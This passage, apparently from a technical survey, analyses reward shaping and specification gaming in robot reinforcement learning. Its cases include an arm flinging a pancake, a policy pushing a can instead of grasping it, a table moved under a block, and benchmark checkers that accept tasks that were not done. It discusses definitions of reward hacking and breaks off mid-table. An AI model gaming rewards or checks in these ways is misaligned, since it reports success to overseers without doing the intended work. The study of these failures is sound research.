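To apply the method to the butter robot, remove the closeness reward and use closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the potential. Set the potential to zero when the session ends, and take γ as 0.99. For a robot standing at closeness 0.9, three choices have these discounted returns:

| What the robot does | Task rewards | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the plate in the next frame | 1.95 | −0.90 | 1.05 |
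| Falls to the floor in the next frame | −2.05 | −0.90 | −2.95 |
| Waits forever | −5.00 | −0.90 | −5.90 |

The shaping column is the same in every row. When the robot reaches the plate, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 0.90 at once and cancels the shaping reward the robot built up on its way. Waiting subtracts 0.009 per frame, which eventually totals the same 0.90. Stopping short doesn't avoid the penalty, so the three choices differ only in their task rewards, which are highest for reaching the plate.

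### Stalling and hurrying in recent systems

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, report stalling on physical robots. Their reward uses a model that estimates progress from camera images, but it is calculated the same way as a reward based on object state. Their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time on average across three real tasks. Without potential-based shaping, the average fell to 41.3%, and they write that the policy learned to reach "good-enough" states and stagnate there.

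They explain this through a reward equal to the plain change in progress, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), with no γ. Its discounted sum does not telescope:

```
return = -Φ(s0) + (1-γ) · [ Φ(s1) + γ·Φ(s2) + γ²·Φ(s3) + ... ]
```

Tan and colleagues conclude that the reward favours reaching a high-progress state and staying there, because every step in that state adds to the bracketed term. This is slightly too strong, since a robot that stands still earns exactly zero per step under the plain change in progress and would still earn something by finishing.

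The stronger reason to stop is risk. At progress 0.9, finishing adds 0.1, while slipping back to the start loses 0.9. If the robot cannot recover from a slip, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. Adding a separate reward of 1 for completion lowers this threshold to 45%. If potential-based shaping is also used, waiting forever loses 0.9 in total, the same as a slip, so any chance of completing the task makes an attempt worthwhile.

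*FlowDPG* (2026) trained a real robot on a sequence that includes opening and reclosing a case, with one reward for progress within a stage and another for completing the stage. Without the completion reward, the robot covered 76% of the stages. According to the paper, this happened because the progress reward alone did not strongly favour finishing a sub-task over hovering near its end.

Repeated rewards can also make a robot hurry. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, with rewards computed from object state. When the robot received a reward at every step for precise placement, it rushed to the wheelchair to collect the reward for longer and placed the person less precisely.

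They changed the reward to the change in precision at each step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the net improvement, whatever path the robot takes. But they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so an improvement at step 100 counts for 0.37 of its value and the same improvement at step 200 counts for 0.13, which leaves some incentive to hurry. Multiplying the new precision by the discount factor before subtracting the old precision, and treating precision as zero at the end of the episode, would remove that incentive.

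### What the theorem does not repair

Shaping does not correct a faulty task reward, as with the block stood on end. Tan and colleagues give their completion reward when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95, so a robot still receives the full reward if the model wrongly estimates its progress at 0.95 or higher.

The butter robot's task rewards have a similar fault. In the table above, falling to the floor scores higher than waiting forever, because the penalty of 0.05 per frame eventually adds up to more than the 2 points lost by falling. With the same discount factor, a robot more than about 86 frames from the plate would earn more by immediately driving off a nearby edge than by delivering the butter. Shaping does not change that ranking. The developer would have to lower the penalty per frame or raise the penalty for falling.

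The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best policy quickly. Suppose a held brick has a potential of 0.25 and a stacked brick has a potential of 1, the sparse stacking reward is kept, and the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode. A policy that has never stacked the brick then gets the same expected return whether it holds the brick or lowers it. Lowering the brick no longer reduces its return, but it still has to find the first stack by chance. A potential that rises smoothly as the brick approaches its place would help more.

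Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of return. The help is therefore limited to a first guess, which experience then corrects. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit also depends on the initial estimates and the task reward, and that adding a suitable constant to the potential can speed up learning.

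A reward based on a poor estimate of progress can lead a robot into an obstacle. In one of Miller and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid has to lift a large ball into a raised box. When the reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, the robot carried the ball to the side of the box and got stuck. It succeeded once they rewarded progress along a rough path up and over the edge. Their path reward is not potential-based, but a potential based on straight-line distance would have the same problem as the first reward, since every route over the edge begins by moving away from the goal.

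Cancellation causes a further difficulty in long tasks. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a robot that lifts an object, carries it almost to the goal and drops it just before the end. The fall cancels the credit for the earlier progress, so the shaped return is nearly the same as if the robot had never grasped the object. The paper's remedy is to record which milestones the robot has reached and include that record in the state on which the potential depends. A late drop then leaves the milestone credit in place, and the theorem still applies because the extra reward is still a difference of potentials.

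## The pancake thrown off the pan

In an earlier experiment by Christine Barron, who also developed the butter robot, a simulated arm had to keep a pancake in a frying pan. Unlike the butter robot, which made its sessions last as long as it could, the arm ended each session early by throwing the pancake away. This earned less reward than holding on to it.

### What the arm earned its reward for

The arm had three limbs connected by joints, and the policy applied a torque to each joint. Barron's first reward was a small fixed amount for every frame of the session, which ended when the pancake hit the floor. Barron thought this would teach the arm to keep the pancake in the pan for as long as possible, but the policy learned to "fling the pancake as far as it possibly could".

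The only fact about the pancake that affected the reward was whether it had touched the floor. The formula did not include height or time off the pan, so the reward was the same for a frame with the pancake in the pan as for one with it in the air. Throwing the pancake raised the total reward only because it delayed the landing.

Barron writes that the arm would have earned more in total by keeping the pancake in the pan than by throwing it, and that training seemed to have got stuck in a local minimum (a local optimum, when training is described as reducing an error). The claim about the pancake's rewards comes from the designer, whereas the claim that stacking would have earned more than flipping the brick is inferred from the published reward values.

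### How long a pancake can stay in the air

A pancake that leaves the pan at height h with upward speed v lands after

```
t = (v + √(v² + 2·g·h)) / g
```

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Barron gives no dimensions, speeds or session length, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They assume a pan 1 metre above the floor, no air resistance, 50 frames per second, a reward of 1 per frame and a time limit of 20 seconds.

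| What happens to the pancake | Upward speed | Time before the session ends | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides off the pan at once | 0 | 0.45 s | 23 |
| Gentle toss | 2 m/s | 0.70 s | 35 |
| Throw | 5 m/s | 1.19 s | 60 |
| Hard throw | 10 m/s | 2.13 s | 107 |
| Stays in the pan | – | 20 s | 1,000 |

The arm would have to throw the pancake at 98 metres per second, to a height of about 490 metres, to earn as much as a full session in the pan. Even if sessions lasted only 5 seconds, it would have to throw the pancake at 24 metres per second, to a height of about 30 metres. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since the drop earns about 21, the hard throw about 66 and the full session about 100.

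Horizontal speed does not appear in the formula. A pancake thrown straight up at 10 metres per second stays in the air for 107 frames. If it is thrown at 45 degrees at the same speed, it travels much farther but stays up for only 79 frames. So if the arm was throwing for distance, it had not found the throw that keeps the pancake up longest. Barron may have meant "far" loosely, or the joints may have produced more speed in one direction than in another.

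### Why training found the throw first

An untrained policy applies more or less random torques, so the pan jerks and tilts and the pancake soon comes off. Some of those jerks happen to send it upwards, and each of these earns a few extra frames. The gain from each extra metre per second of upward speed also increases, from about 5 frames at a standstill to nearly 10 at 10 metres per second. A throw needs only one well-timed push, which the policy can therefore improve a little at a time.

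Balancing the pancake requires the right torques in every frame to hold up the arm's weight and correct the pan's tilt. Suppose a policy has the same chance of losing the pancake in each frame, and the pancake then takes 23 frames to fall. To earn more on average than the 5-metre-per-second throw, the policy must keep that chance below 1 in 37. To beat the hard throw, it must keep it below 1 in 84. Even at 1 in 1,000, only about 37% of sessions would reach the time limit. A policy that already throws also loses reward by throwing less hard. If it slows the throw from 5 to 4 metres per second, it loses about 9 frames, well before it has learned to balance anything.

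Irpan guesses at a similar history for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed. In one training run, it ended up travelling on its back. In Irpan's account, falling forward earned more than standing still, so the policy learned to do it consistently. It then found that a burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping every time, learning to move upside down was probably easier than learning to get up and run. Each change in behaviour also changed the data the policy learned from.

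*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) derives a version of this effect for policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when their reward exceeds the policy's current average. A bad output can stall learning if its proxy reward is above the policy's starting average but below that of the best output. The throw fits this description, since 60 lies between 23 and 1,000. The analysis covers a policy that produces one output at a time, which is simpler than controlling an arm. It also predicts slower progress rather than a permanent halt, so more training might have taught the arm to stop throwing the pancake, but Barron changed the reward instead.

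### Paying for closeness to the centre of the pan

Barron kept the reward for each frame and added points for how close the pancake was to the centre of the pan. With this reward the arm kept the pancake in the pan until the end of the session. Its movements were "hilariously noisy", and Barron smoothed them by adjusting physics settings such as friction.

Suppose the new term adds 1 per frame when the pancake is at the centre of the pan and nothing once it has left the pan. Under the first reward, an arm that holds the pancake for 30 frames and then lets it slide off earns 53, less than the 60 it would earn by throwing it immediately at 5 metres per second. With the new term, the same hold earns up to 83 and the throw about 61. The new term also gives earlier feedback, because the reward drops as soon as the pancake starts to slide, while the first reward stays the same until the pancake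 lands, at least 23 frames after the mistake that lost it.

The same kind of reward, given at every frame for being close, made the butter robot stall. It does no harm here because staying close is the whole task.

*Example Learning Environments*, Unity's guide to the sample tasks in its machine-learning toolkit, describes a task similar to the pancake one, in which an agent balances a ball on its head. The agent earns 0.1 for every step the ball stays there and loses 1 if it falls off. Taken literally, this reward gives the agent nothing for the time the ball spends in the air. The penalty alone would not have discouraged throwing, because the agent incurs it whether it drops the ball or throws it.

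Barron later made throwing pancakes the goal, with a plate as the target. The policy now set the rotation of each limb directly, as on many real robot arms. The plate stayed still until the arm's reward passed 60. Barron then moved it to random positions up to 0.4 metres away along each horizontal axis, and later up to 0.8 and 1.2 metres.

### How the story reached the lists

Barron's project was probably among the winners of a contest that Unity opened in December 2017. Unity's *Introducing the winners of the first ML-Agents challenge* begins with an entry about making the perfect pancake without "any real cooking skills", which matches Barron's joke about being unable to cook. The announcement does not mention the throw.

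The entry in the public list of specification gaming examples credits Cosmin Paduraru for the example and describes a robot that threw the pancake as high as possible to maximise its time away from the ground. This gets the reward roughly right, since the session ended only when the pancake hit the floor. But the entry changes "far" to "high" and omits Barron's remark that holding the pancake would have earned more.

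The omission matters because when Victoria Krakovna started the list in 2018, she aimed to collect clear hacks and leave out solutions that were merely suboptimal. By Barron's account, the throw was suboptimal. Krakovna has said she shortened some of the summaries, so the remark may have been cut in editing, or the submission may never have included it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, a newer collection that Krakovna co-wrote. In 16 of them, the researchers who saw the behaviour describe it for the first time. For some of the others, the team asked the original authors for details.

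### Whether the throw counts as gaming

The throw clearly fails the second half of the proxy-outcome test, because the pancake does not stay in the pan. The first half is harder to apply because the reward accumulates frame by frame and has no pass mark, unlike the brick's height threshold of 3 centimetres. The throw earns more than twice as much as a drop and about a sixteenth as much as a full session, so whether it satisfies the proxy depends on which of the two it is compared with.

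One answer is that the behaviour is what counts. Training raised the proxy, the arm did something the designer did not want, and it did so because of what the proxy left out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "optimising" in this sense, for any search that tends to find higher proxy rewards, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They point out that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal for the proxy. Their formal definition calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

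```
J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B)   and   J_true(A) > J_true(B)
```

where J is the expected return. Let A be the arm that holds the pancake for 30 frames and B the arm that throws it immediately, and let the true reward be the number of frames in the pan. The proxy prefers the throw, 60 to 53, and the true reward prefers the hold, 30 to 0. Barron's first reward is therefore hackable.

Almost every other reward is hackable too. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy the same. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing two rewards are hackable does not show whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

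The other answer is to judge the reward by its best policy. In *Q-Learning Lab*, a tool for teaching reinforcement learning, Jueng (2026) describes an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that receives 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away, loses 0.1 for each earlier step, and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. If a student changes the pit's reward to +5, the agent starts diving into pits. Jueng calls this an exploration failure, though it looks like reward hacking, because the best policy still walks to the goal, for a return of 9.3 against 4.7 for the nearest pit. If the student raises the pit's reward to +20, the agent behaves the same way, but the reward is now at fault because diving is the best policy.

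By Jueng's standard, the pancake throw is an exploration failure. This agrees with Irpan's narrower use of "reward hacking", and with *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which lists a mediocre reward for a bad output separately from reward hacking. The standard is usually hard to apply to robots, because nobody can calculate the exact best policy for a typical robot arm as Jueng can for 25 grid cells. Barron's case is unusually easy because every frame gives the same reward, so no policy can get more total reward than one that lasts the full session.

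Holding the pancake in the pan, as intended, was one of the best policies under the reward, but other ways of getting a full session would earn just as much. The arm could balance the pancake on one of its limbs until time ran out. It could also throw the pancake past the edge of the simulated floor, if the floor had an edge and the pancake kept falling.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by a policy separately from the hackability of a proxy reward. Both definitions start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

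If the base policy is an arm that usually holds the pancake for about 50 frames before losing it, the throwing arm is reward hacking, because it keeps the pancake in the pan for less time. The reward itself is hackable if any of the policies tied for optimal does worse than the base policy. It is therefore not hackable if holding the pancake in the pan is the only way to last a full session, but it is hackable if balancing the pancake on a limb also works, even though the arm never learned to do that. The choice of base policy also matters, since an arm that takes 10 frames to wind up its throw is an improvement on an untrained arm that loses the pancake within 5 frames.

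*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking as only the condition on the optimal policy. That condition does not cover a suboptimal policy like the throw.

Which answer is right affects what a designer should do next. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and warn that a better algorithm may find unintended solutions that a weaker one would miss. The throw is evidence against this view, since an algorithm that explored better might have found balancing under the original reward. But Krakovna and colleagues also count shaping rewards and the training environment as part of the specification. By that definition, a reward that makes throwing much easier to discover than holding is a poor specification, whatever its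 best policy is.

The success of Barron's new reward doesn't show whether the original reward was at fault, because a shaping reward can help a policy find behaviour that the old reward already favoured. It would be more informative to take the arm that had learned to hold the pancake and keep training it under the original reward. If it kept holding the pancake, the first arm had probably never found that behaviour. If it drifted towards some other way of keeping the pancake off the floor, the original reward would be at fault too.

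## Objects brought to the target by an unplanned route

The pancake throw is hard to classify because Barron's reward had no success threshold. In other cases, the robot clearly met the measured condition, and the object arguably ended up where the designer wanted it, but by a route nobody had planned. The result of the proxy-outcome test then depends on whether the intended outcome includes any requirement about the route.

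### The can and the pot

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. In the "move can pot" task, the robot has to move a can to a spot beside a pot on the same table.

The model first learned to imitate demonstrations. In every demonstration of this task, the robot grasped the can, moved it and set it down. Li and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated scenes, using a sparse reward. An attempt earned 1 if RoboTwin's success checker, a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state, labelled it a success, and 0 otherwise. After this stage, the policy pushed the can to the pot without grasping it, a behaviour Li and colleagues call "pushcut",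 for push-driven shortcut.

They saw it again in two similar tasks, where the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning for models that had imitated 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task, and includes a bottle task for comparison.

| Task | 100 demonstrations: before | After | 1,000 demonstrations: before | After |
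|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the can beside the pot | 9.4% | 51.6% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place A to the left of B | 7.8% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place A to the right of B | 7.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% | 4.3% | 29.7% | 68.3% |

Li and colleagues do not report how often the trained policy pushed, so it is unclear how much pushing contributed to the gains on the can task. A robot cannot pick up a bottle by pushing it, but success on the bottle task rose by 38.6 percentage points from the 1,000-demonstration start, compared with 33.1 on the can task, so some of the improvement with the can may also have come from better grasping.

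### How the policy could have learned to push

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same scene. Li and colleagues sampled eight attempts at a time and gave each one a score, called its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward - mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely. If the policy reaches for the can, misses the grasp and happens to shove the can into place, that attempt gets the same advantage as a clean grasp would have. Li and colleagues do not trace where the first pushes came from, but failed grasps are a plausible source.

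Several of their settings made the policy more likely to learn to repeat such accidents. They sampled actions more randomly than usual during training and let the probability of an unlikely action grow faster. They also removed a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, here a model that grasped objects. Had they kept it, a policy that switched to pushing would have been penalized for every departure from the demonstrations.

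The reward has no term for speed, but the training formula averages over the actions in each attempt, so each action in a short success counts for more than each action in a long one. If a push takes half as many steps as a grasp, each of its actions gets twice the weight, which may have favoured pushing slightly. A push probably also has fewer ways to go wrong, since the fingers do not need to close at the right place.

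This kind of learning requires an occasional success. When all eight attempts in a group fail, they receive the same reward and there is nothing to compare, so Li and colleagues discarded such groups. A model that had seen no demonstrations of the tasks started at 0% and stayed there. If attempts are independent, about 55% of groups would contain at least one success at a success rate of 9.4%, and about 93% would at 28.1%. These figures are rough because actions were less random in the tests that measured the success rates than in training. Popov and colleagues had the same problem earlier with their sparse stacking reward.

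### A discovery or a shortcut

Li and colleagues present pushing as a discovery. They compare it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new reasoning habits during reinforcement learning, and call it more efficient than the demonstrated solution. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a novel phenomenon in the abstract of the ICLR conference version.

They also credit the sparse reward. Grasping and pushing earn the same reward of 1 for success, so the policy was free to try either, whereas rewards for intermediate steps would have tied it to one procedure. This seems right, since a bonus for raising the can off the table, like the one Popov and colleagues used for the brick, would have favoured lifting. But giving both routes the same reward also leaves the policy no reason to avoid pushing when pushing does harm.

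The efficiency claim has less support because they don't compare the time or number of steps the two methods take. They also rely on the success checker to decide that the task was done, and whether that is adequate depends on what the task was.

The only verb in the task's name is "move", and Li and colleagues describe the objective as transporting the can to a position next to the pot. Pushing the can there would satisfy both the name and this description. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide to the benchmark that refers readers to the official documentation, gives a longer description. In it, the robot is to "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot", and the next sentence mentions grasping the can and moving it upward. The entries for the left and right tasks start with "place" but also call for a grasp.

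By that wording, the pushing policy skipped part of the task, but the longer descriptions look like directions for whoever programs the demonstrations. The entry for the left-hand task, for example, includes a tip to subtract 0.13 from one coordinate of the target. RoboTwin gives policies short sentences as instructions, with many variants for each task. For putting one object to the left of another, they include "place", "set" and "move beside". "Place" suggests holding an object and letting go of it, but few people would object if they asked someone to place a can by the stove and that person slid it there.

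The success checker doesn't show whether the hand ever held the can either. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboTwin's checkers often read the gripper opening that the policy commanded. A policy can end with the gripper open without having grasped the can.

### When a push would let the user down

For someone who only wants the can next to the pot, pushing is fine. Other users might want more:

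| What the user wants | The robot slides the can over | The robot lifts the can and sets it down |
|---|---|---|
| The can beside the pot | Achieved | Achieved |
| The can beside the pot, with nothing spilled | Depends on how it pushes | Depends on how it carries |
| The can on a raised stand beside the pot | Not achieved | Achieved |
| A recording of a good grasp, to train another robot | Not achieved | Achieved |

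The second row is the most likely to matter in a kitchen. An open can or a full cup may tip over when a robot pushes it, or it may stay upright and spill.

Whether it tips depends mainly on where the hand touches it. To slide an object slowly, the hand has to overcome friction, which is the friction coefficient μ times the object's weight. Pushing at height h turns the object about its leading bottom edge, and its weight resists from a distance r, the radius of the base. It tips instead of sliding if

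```
h > r / μ
```

A drinks can has a radius of about 3.3 centimetres. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the hand will tip the can by pushing it more than 6.6 centimetres above the table, a little over halfway up. This limit doesn't depend on weight, so it is the same for a full can and an empty one. On a rubber mat with a coefficient of 0.8, it drops to about 4 centimetres.

Spilling depends on acceleration. In a steadily accelerating cup, the surface of the liquid tilts with a slope equal to the acceleration divided by gravity. If the cup has an inner radius of 3.5 centimetres and the liquid is 1 centimetre below the rim, the liquid reaches the rim at about 2.8 metres per second squared. A hand moving at 0.3 metres per second exceeds this if it brings the cup up to its own speed in a tenth of a second. A robot could push gently, and it could also spill a cup by carrying it carelessly.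 But a reward based on the can's final position gives the robot no reason to be gentle in either case, and a can simulated as a solid body contains no liquid to spill.

To prevent spills, a designer should describe the desired state of the world, as the proxy-outcome test requires: "The can beside the pot, with its contents still inside." This leaves the robot free to push the can when pushing is safe. "Pick up the can" prescribes a method and doesn't rule out spills, since a robot can grasp a container and still spill half its contents. In the last row of the table, the user wants the grasp itself, so no description of where the can ends up would be enough.

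How well pushing would work on a real table is unknown. Li and colleagues tested their simulation-trained policies on two physical arms, but the four tasks they used did not include the can task or the left and right tasks. Average success over the four rose from 17.5% before reinforcement learning to 38.5% after it.

### The box that bounced over the wall

In *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019) trained a simulated arm to get a box to a target on the far side of a ditch or a wall 3 centimetres high, which it could not do by pushing. In most versions of the task, the target was always out of the arm's reach. Each episode lasted 60 steps, and the reward was −1 for every step in which the box was not at the target and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected the robot to learn to throw the box.

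The policy learned to punch the box. The simulated box was flexible, so when the robot pressed it hard against the table and let go, it sprang over the obstacle. The policy received no information about the box's elasticity and learned to exploit it through trial and error. It later learned to grab and throw the box as well, which often earned a higher reward than punching.

The researchers trained the arm with DDPG, the algorithm used for the brick, and hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time with the target replaced by a place the object reached. An attempt that misses by 20 centimetres then becomes a successful example for a different target. This makes sparse rewards much easier to learn from, but any way of moving the object also produces useful training examples, because the relabelling depends only on where the object went.

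Vargas and colleagues call the punch creative, and it fully achieves the outcome "the box is at the target". If the box were a parcel, the sender would probably state the outcome as "the box is at the target and its contents are intact", and slamming it into the table would fail. Throwing it, as the researchers had planned, might also fail. Judging the punch by its difference from the plan would therefore miss the problem, because the planned route can also be unsafe.

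### The table that moved with the block

The public list of specification gaming examples includes another arm trained with hindsight experience replay. Its task was to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it got the block there by moving the table.

The list gives no reward formula, but the behaviour makes sense if the simulator measured the positions of both the block and the target relative to the room, because moving the table would then move the block even if the block stayed still on the table. Hindsight replay would have helped the policy learn this, since a knock that shifted the table by 3 centimetres would also count as a successful 3-centimetre move of the block.

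The arm brought the block to the target coordinates by sliding the table, so the block never left its original spot on the table. This achieves the goal if the goal is a set of coordinates, but not if it is a spot on the table. Most people would choose the second definition, since a person who asks for a cup at the other end of the table does not expect the table to slide. A designer could use that definition in the reward by measuring the block's position relative to the table. Moving the block along with the table would then earn nothing, although the arm could still jerk the table out from under the block.

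The first wording is right when only the block's position in the room matters, such as when a fixed camera has to photograph it or a second robot bolted to the floor has to pick it up. The designer would probably still want to know that the table was loose.

### The gripper that opened anyway

Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best controllers, to find ways for a simulated arm to move a box. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that they disabled the gripper, which should have limited the arm to clumsy pushes. The algorithm still found movements that pressed the gripper against the box hard enough to force the gripper open, so the arm could hold the box.

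In the can example, the robot could grasp but pushed instead. Here its gripper was disabled, so in theory it could only push, yet it managed to grasp the box. The object's position was as good as before in both cases, and the dispute is about what the experimenter intended by disabling the gripper.

If the experiment was meant to test where the arm can move the box when the gripper's motor fails, forcing the fingers open is a legitimate solution, and a valuable one for a damaged robot, provided real fingers would give way the same way. If it was meant to test where the arm can move the box without holding it, the result is invalid because the arm held the box. Switching off the motor is a reasonable setup for the first test, but the second would require the experimenter to lock the fingers or reject any attempt in which they close around the box.

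### Blocks flicked from the side

In the last case, the designers noticed the unplanned route and changed the reward. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) let a simulated arm play with blocks, without any task, for the equivalent of about six and a half hours. A set of neural networks learned from this play to predict how the blocks would respond to the arm's movements.

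For the tasks that followed, a planner chose the actions instead of a trained policy. It drew 128 candidate sequences of 30 actions each, used the networks to predict where each sequence would lead, refined the best ones, and carried out a single action before planning again. Because the planner searches directly for high reward, a loophole in the reward formula can show up without a long period of training.

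One task was to flip each block by a quarter turn. In slightly simplified notation, the reward at each step was

```
reward = sum over blocks of (0 if |angle - 90°| < 5°, else -1)
         - 0.001 * distance(gripper, its starting position)
```

The first line of the reward uses one rotation angle per block, not the block's position. Sancaktar and colleagues report that the second line, the distance term, helped the planner to flip blocks in place, "as opposed to flicking objects from the side". With the full reward, the planner turned 94% of blocks with two on the table and 83% with six. They do not give the corresponding figures without the distance term.

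Unlike the Duplo brick, these blocks were meant to be flipped, and the complaint was about how they turned over. A flicked block that comes to rest at 90 degrees satisfies "each block has made a quarter turn" but not "each block has made a quarter turn where it stood", because it has tumbled to another spot. This would matter if the next task were to stack the blocks, especially since a hard flick can send a block out of the arm's reach.

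The correction is small. If the gripper spends all 30 planned steps 20 centimetres from its starting position, the distance term subtracts a total of 0.006 from the reward, while getting one block to the right angle one step sooner adds 1. The term can therefore do little more than break ties between plans that turn the blocks equally fast. If a flick were even one step quicker than a flip in place, the planner would still choose the flick.

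The term also constrains the gripper, although the narrower outcome is about the blocks. It barely penalizes a flick from close to the starting position, but penalizes a careful flip at the far end of the table more. To express the narrower outcome in the reward, the designer could penalize how far each block has moved from its original position, which the simulator already stores. The planner could then use any arm movement that left the blocks where they were.

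## Benchmark checks that report success when the task was not done

SimpleVLA-RL rewarded its policy for pushing the can because RoboTwin's success checker accepted the result. Researchers usually use such checkers to evaluate finished policies rather than to train them, and rank the policies by the share of episodes the checker accepts. The checker is still a proxy, like the reward formulas for the brick and the pancake, because it uses a few numbers about objects to determine whether the task was completed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that benchmarks report success rates far more often than the error rates of the checks behind them.

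In November 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit of the checkers in the simulated benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They call it a phantom success when the checker accepts an episode in which the robot did not carry out the instruction, and a silent failure when it rejects one in which the robot did. In the cube-lifting example, accepting a cube that hops over the height threshold and falls back is a phantom success, and rejecting a cube held 1 centimetre up is a silent failure.

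### What an expert demonstration leaves untested

Developers often test a checker on an expert demonstration. RoboTwin 2.0 has a scripted expert for each task and scores policies only in starting scenes where the expert passes the checker. The expert's success shows that the task is possible in that scene and that the checker accepts one way of doing it. A checker that always returned "success" would also pass this test, so the test does not show that the checker rejects anything.

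The checker for RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task does not test for shaking, so it accepts a bottle that the robot has only lifted 3 centimetres. The checker for "pick dual bottles" requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction does not mention, so a robot that picks up both bottles elsewhere fails. The expert's runs do not reveal either error, because the expert shakes the bottle in the first task and brings both bottles to the centre in the second. But a learned policy may stop early or finish in a different way. The benchmark also ends an episode at the first state the checker accepts, so a momentary match counts as success.

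A simple extra test is to run the checker on a scene where nothing happens. *DexEngine* (2026), which turns human demonstrations into robot data, uses a scene for evaluation only if the checker passes the recorded motion and fails an object held still at its starting position. This would have caught a fault that *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware between counters. The two counters could be the same one, which made the task complete before the robot moved. When such scenes were excluded, the success rate of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, fell from 20% to 0%. But a motionless object would not have exposed the "shake bottle" error, because that checker gives a wrong result only after the robot has done part of the task.

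### How SimAudit looks for errors

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a pipeline in which language models search for states that a checker gets wrong. Its four steps are read, guess, stage and review. RoboTwin's "place object stand" task, in which the robot must put an object on a stand, shows how they work.

In the reading step, a model receives the instruction and the task's code, including the checker. It first uses only the instruction to write down what must be true when the task is done, then uses only the code to write down what the checker accepts. Separating the two keeps the checker's conditions from influencing how the model interprets the task. In this case the object must be on the stand, but the checker accepts any object within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally, provided the last command to both grippers was to open. It does not test height or contact.

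The model then guesses up to four states in which the checker's result would differ from a person's judgment, and identifies the line of code responsible for each. For the stand, it guessed that the robot might hold the object above the stand, send the open command while the fingers were still closed, set the object down off-centre, or push the stand along with the object.

The model stages a guess by writing a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using robot motions under simulated physics where possible. For the first guess, the program grasped a computer mouse, carried it over the stand, raised it and commanded the gripper to open. The checker returned "failure" before the command and "success" one physics step after it. The episode ended with the mouse still between the fingers, 21 centimetres above the stand.

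A different model receives pictures of the scene from several cameras, along with the instruction and the checker's verdicts, but not the code. It decides whether the pictures show a real disagreement and rejects states that no robot could reach, such as an object floating in mid-air because the program placed it there.

The pipeline proposed 568 states across 142 tasks, the full four per task. The checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 cases. The review rejected about two-thirds of these, and after removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. Relying only on the checker's verdict would have given about three times as many. Of the 91 RoboTwin cases that reached the review, 37 were unreachable states, 19 were wrong about the scene or the task, three did not show the claimed state, one was a duplicate, and 31 were distinct defects.

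Two people independently confirmed all 61 defects and found no valid ones in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. The reported defects are therefore probably real, but these checks do not measure how many others the pipeline missed. It tried only four ideas per task, so 61 should be treated as a lower bound. Repeating the search would cost an average of $0.78 in model usage and take 18 minutes per task.

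### Five causes

Of the 61 defects, 40 are phantom successes and 21 are silent failures. Song and colleagues assign each one a main cause:

| Cause | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | 0 | The robot lifts the bottle without shaking it, and passes. |
| Proxy signal (an indirect measurement) | 10 | 6 | The command to open the gripper counts as letting go. |
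| Unstated requirement | 0 | 15 | A digit 8 fails because it is rotated by half a turn. |
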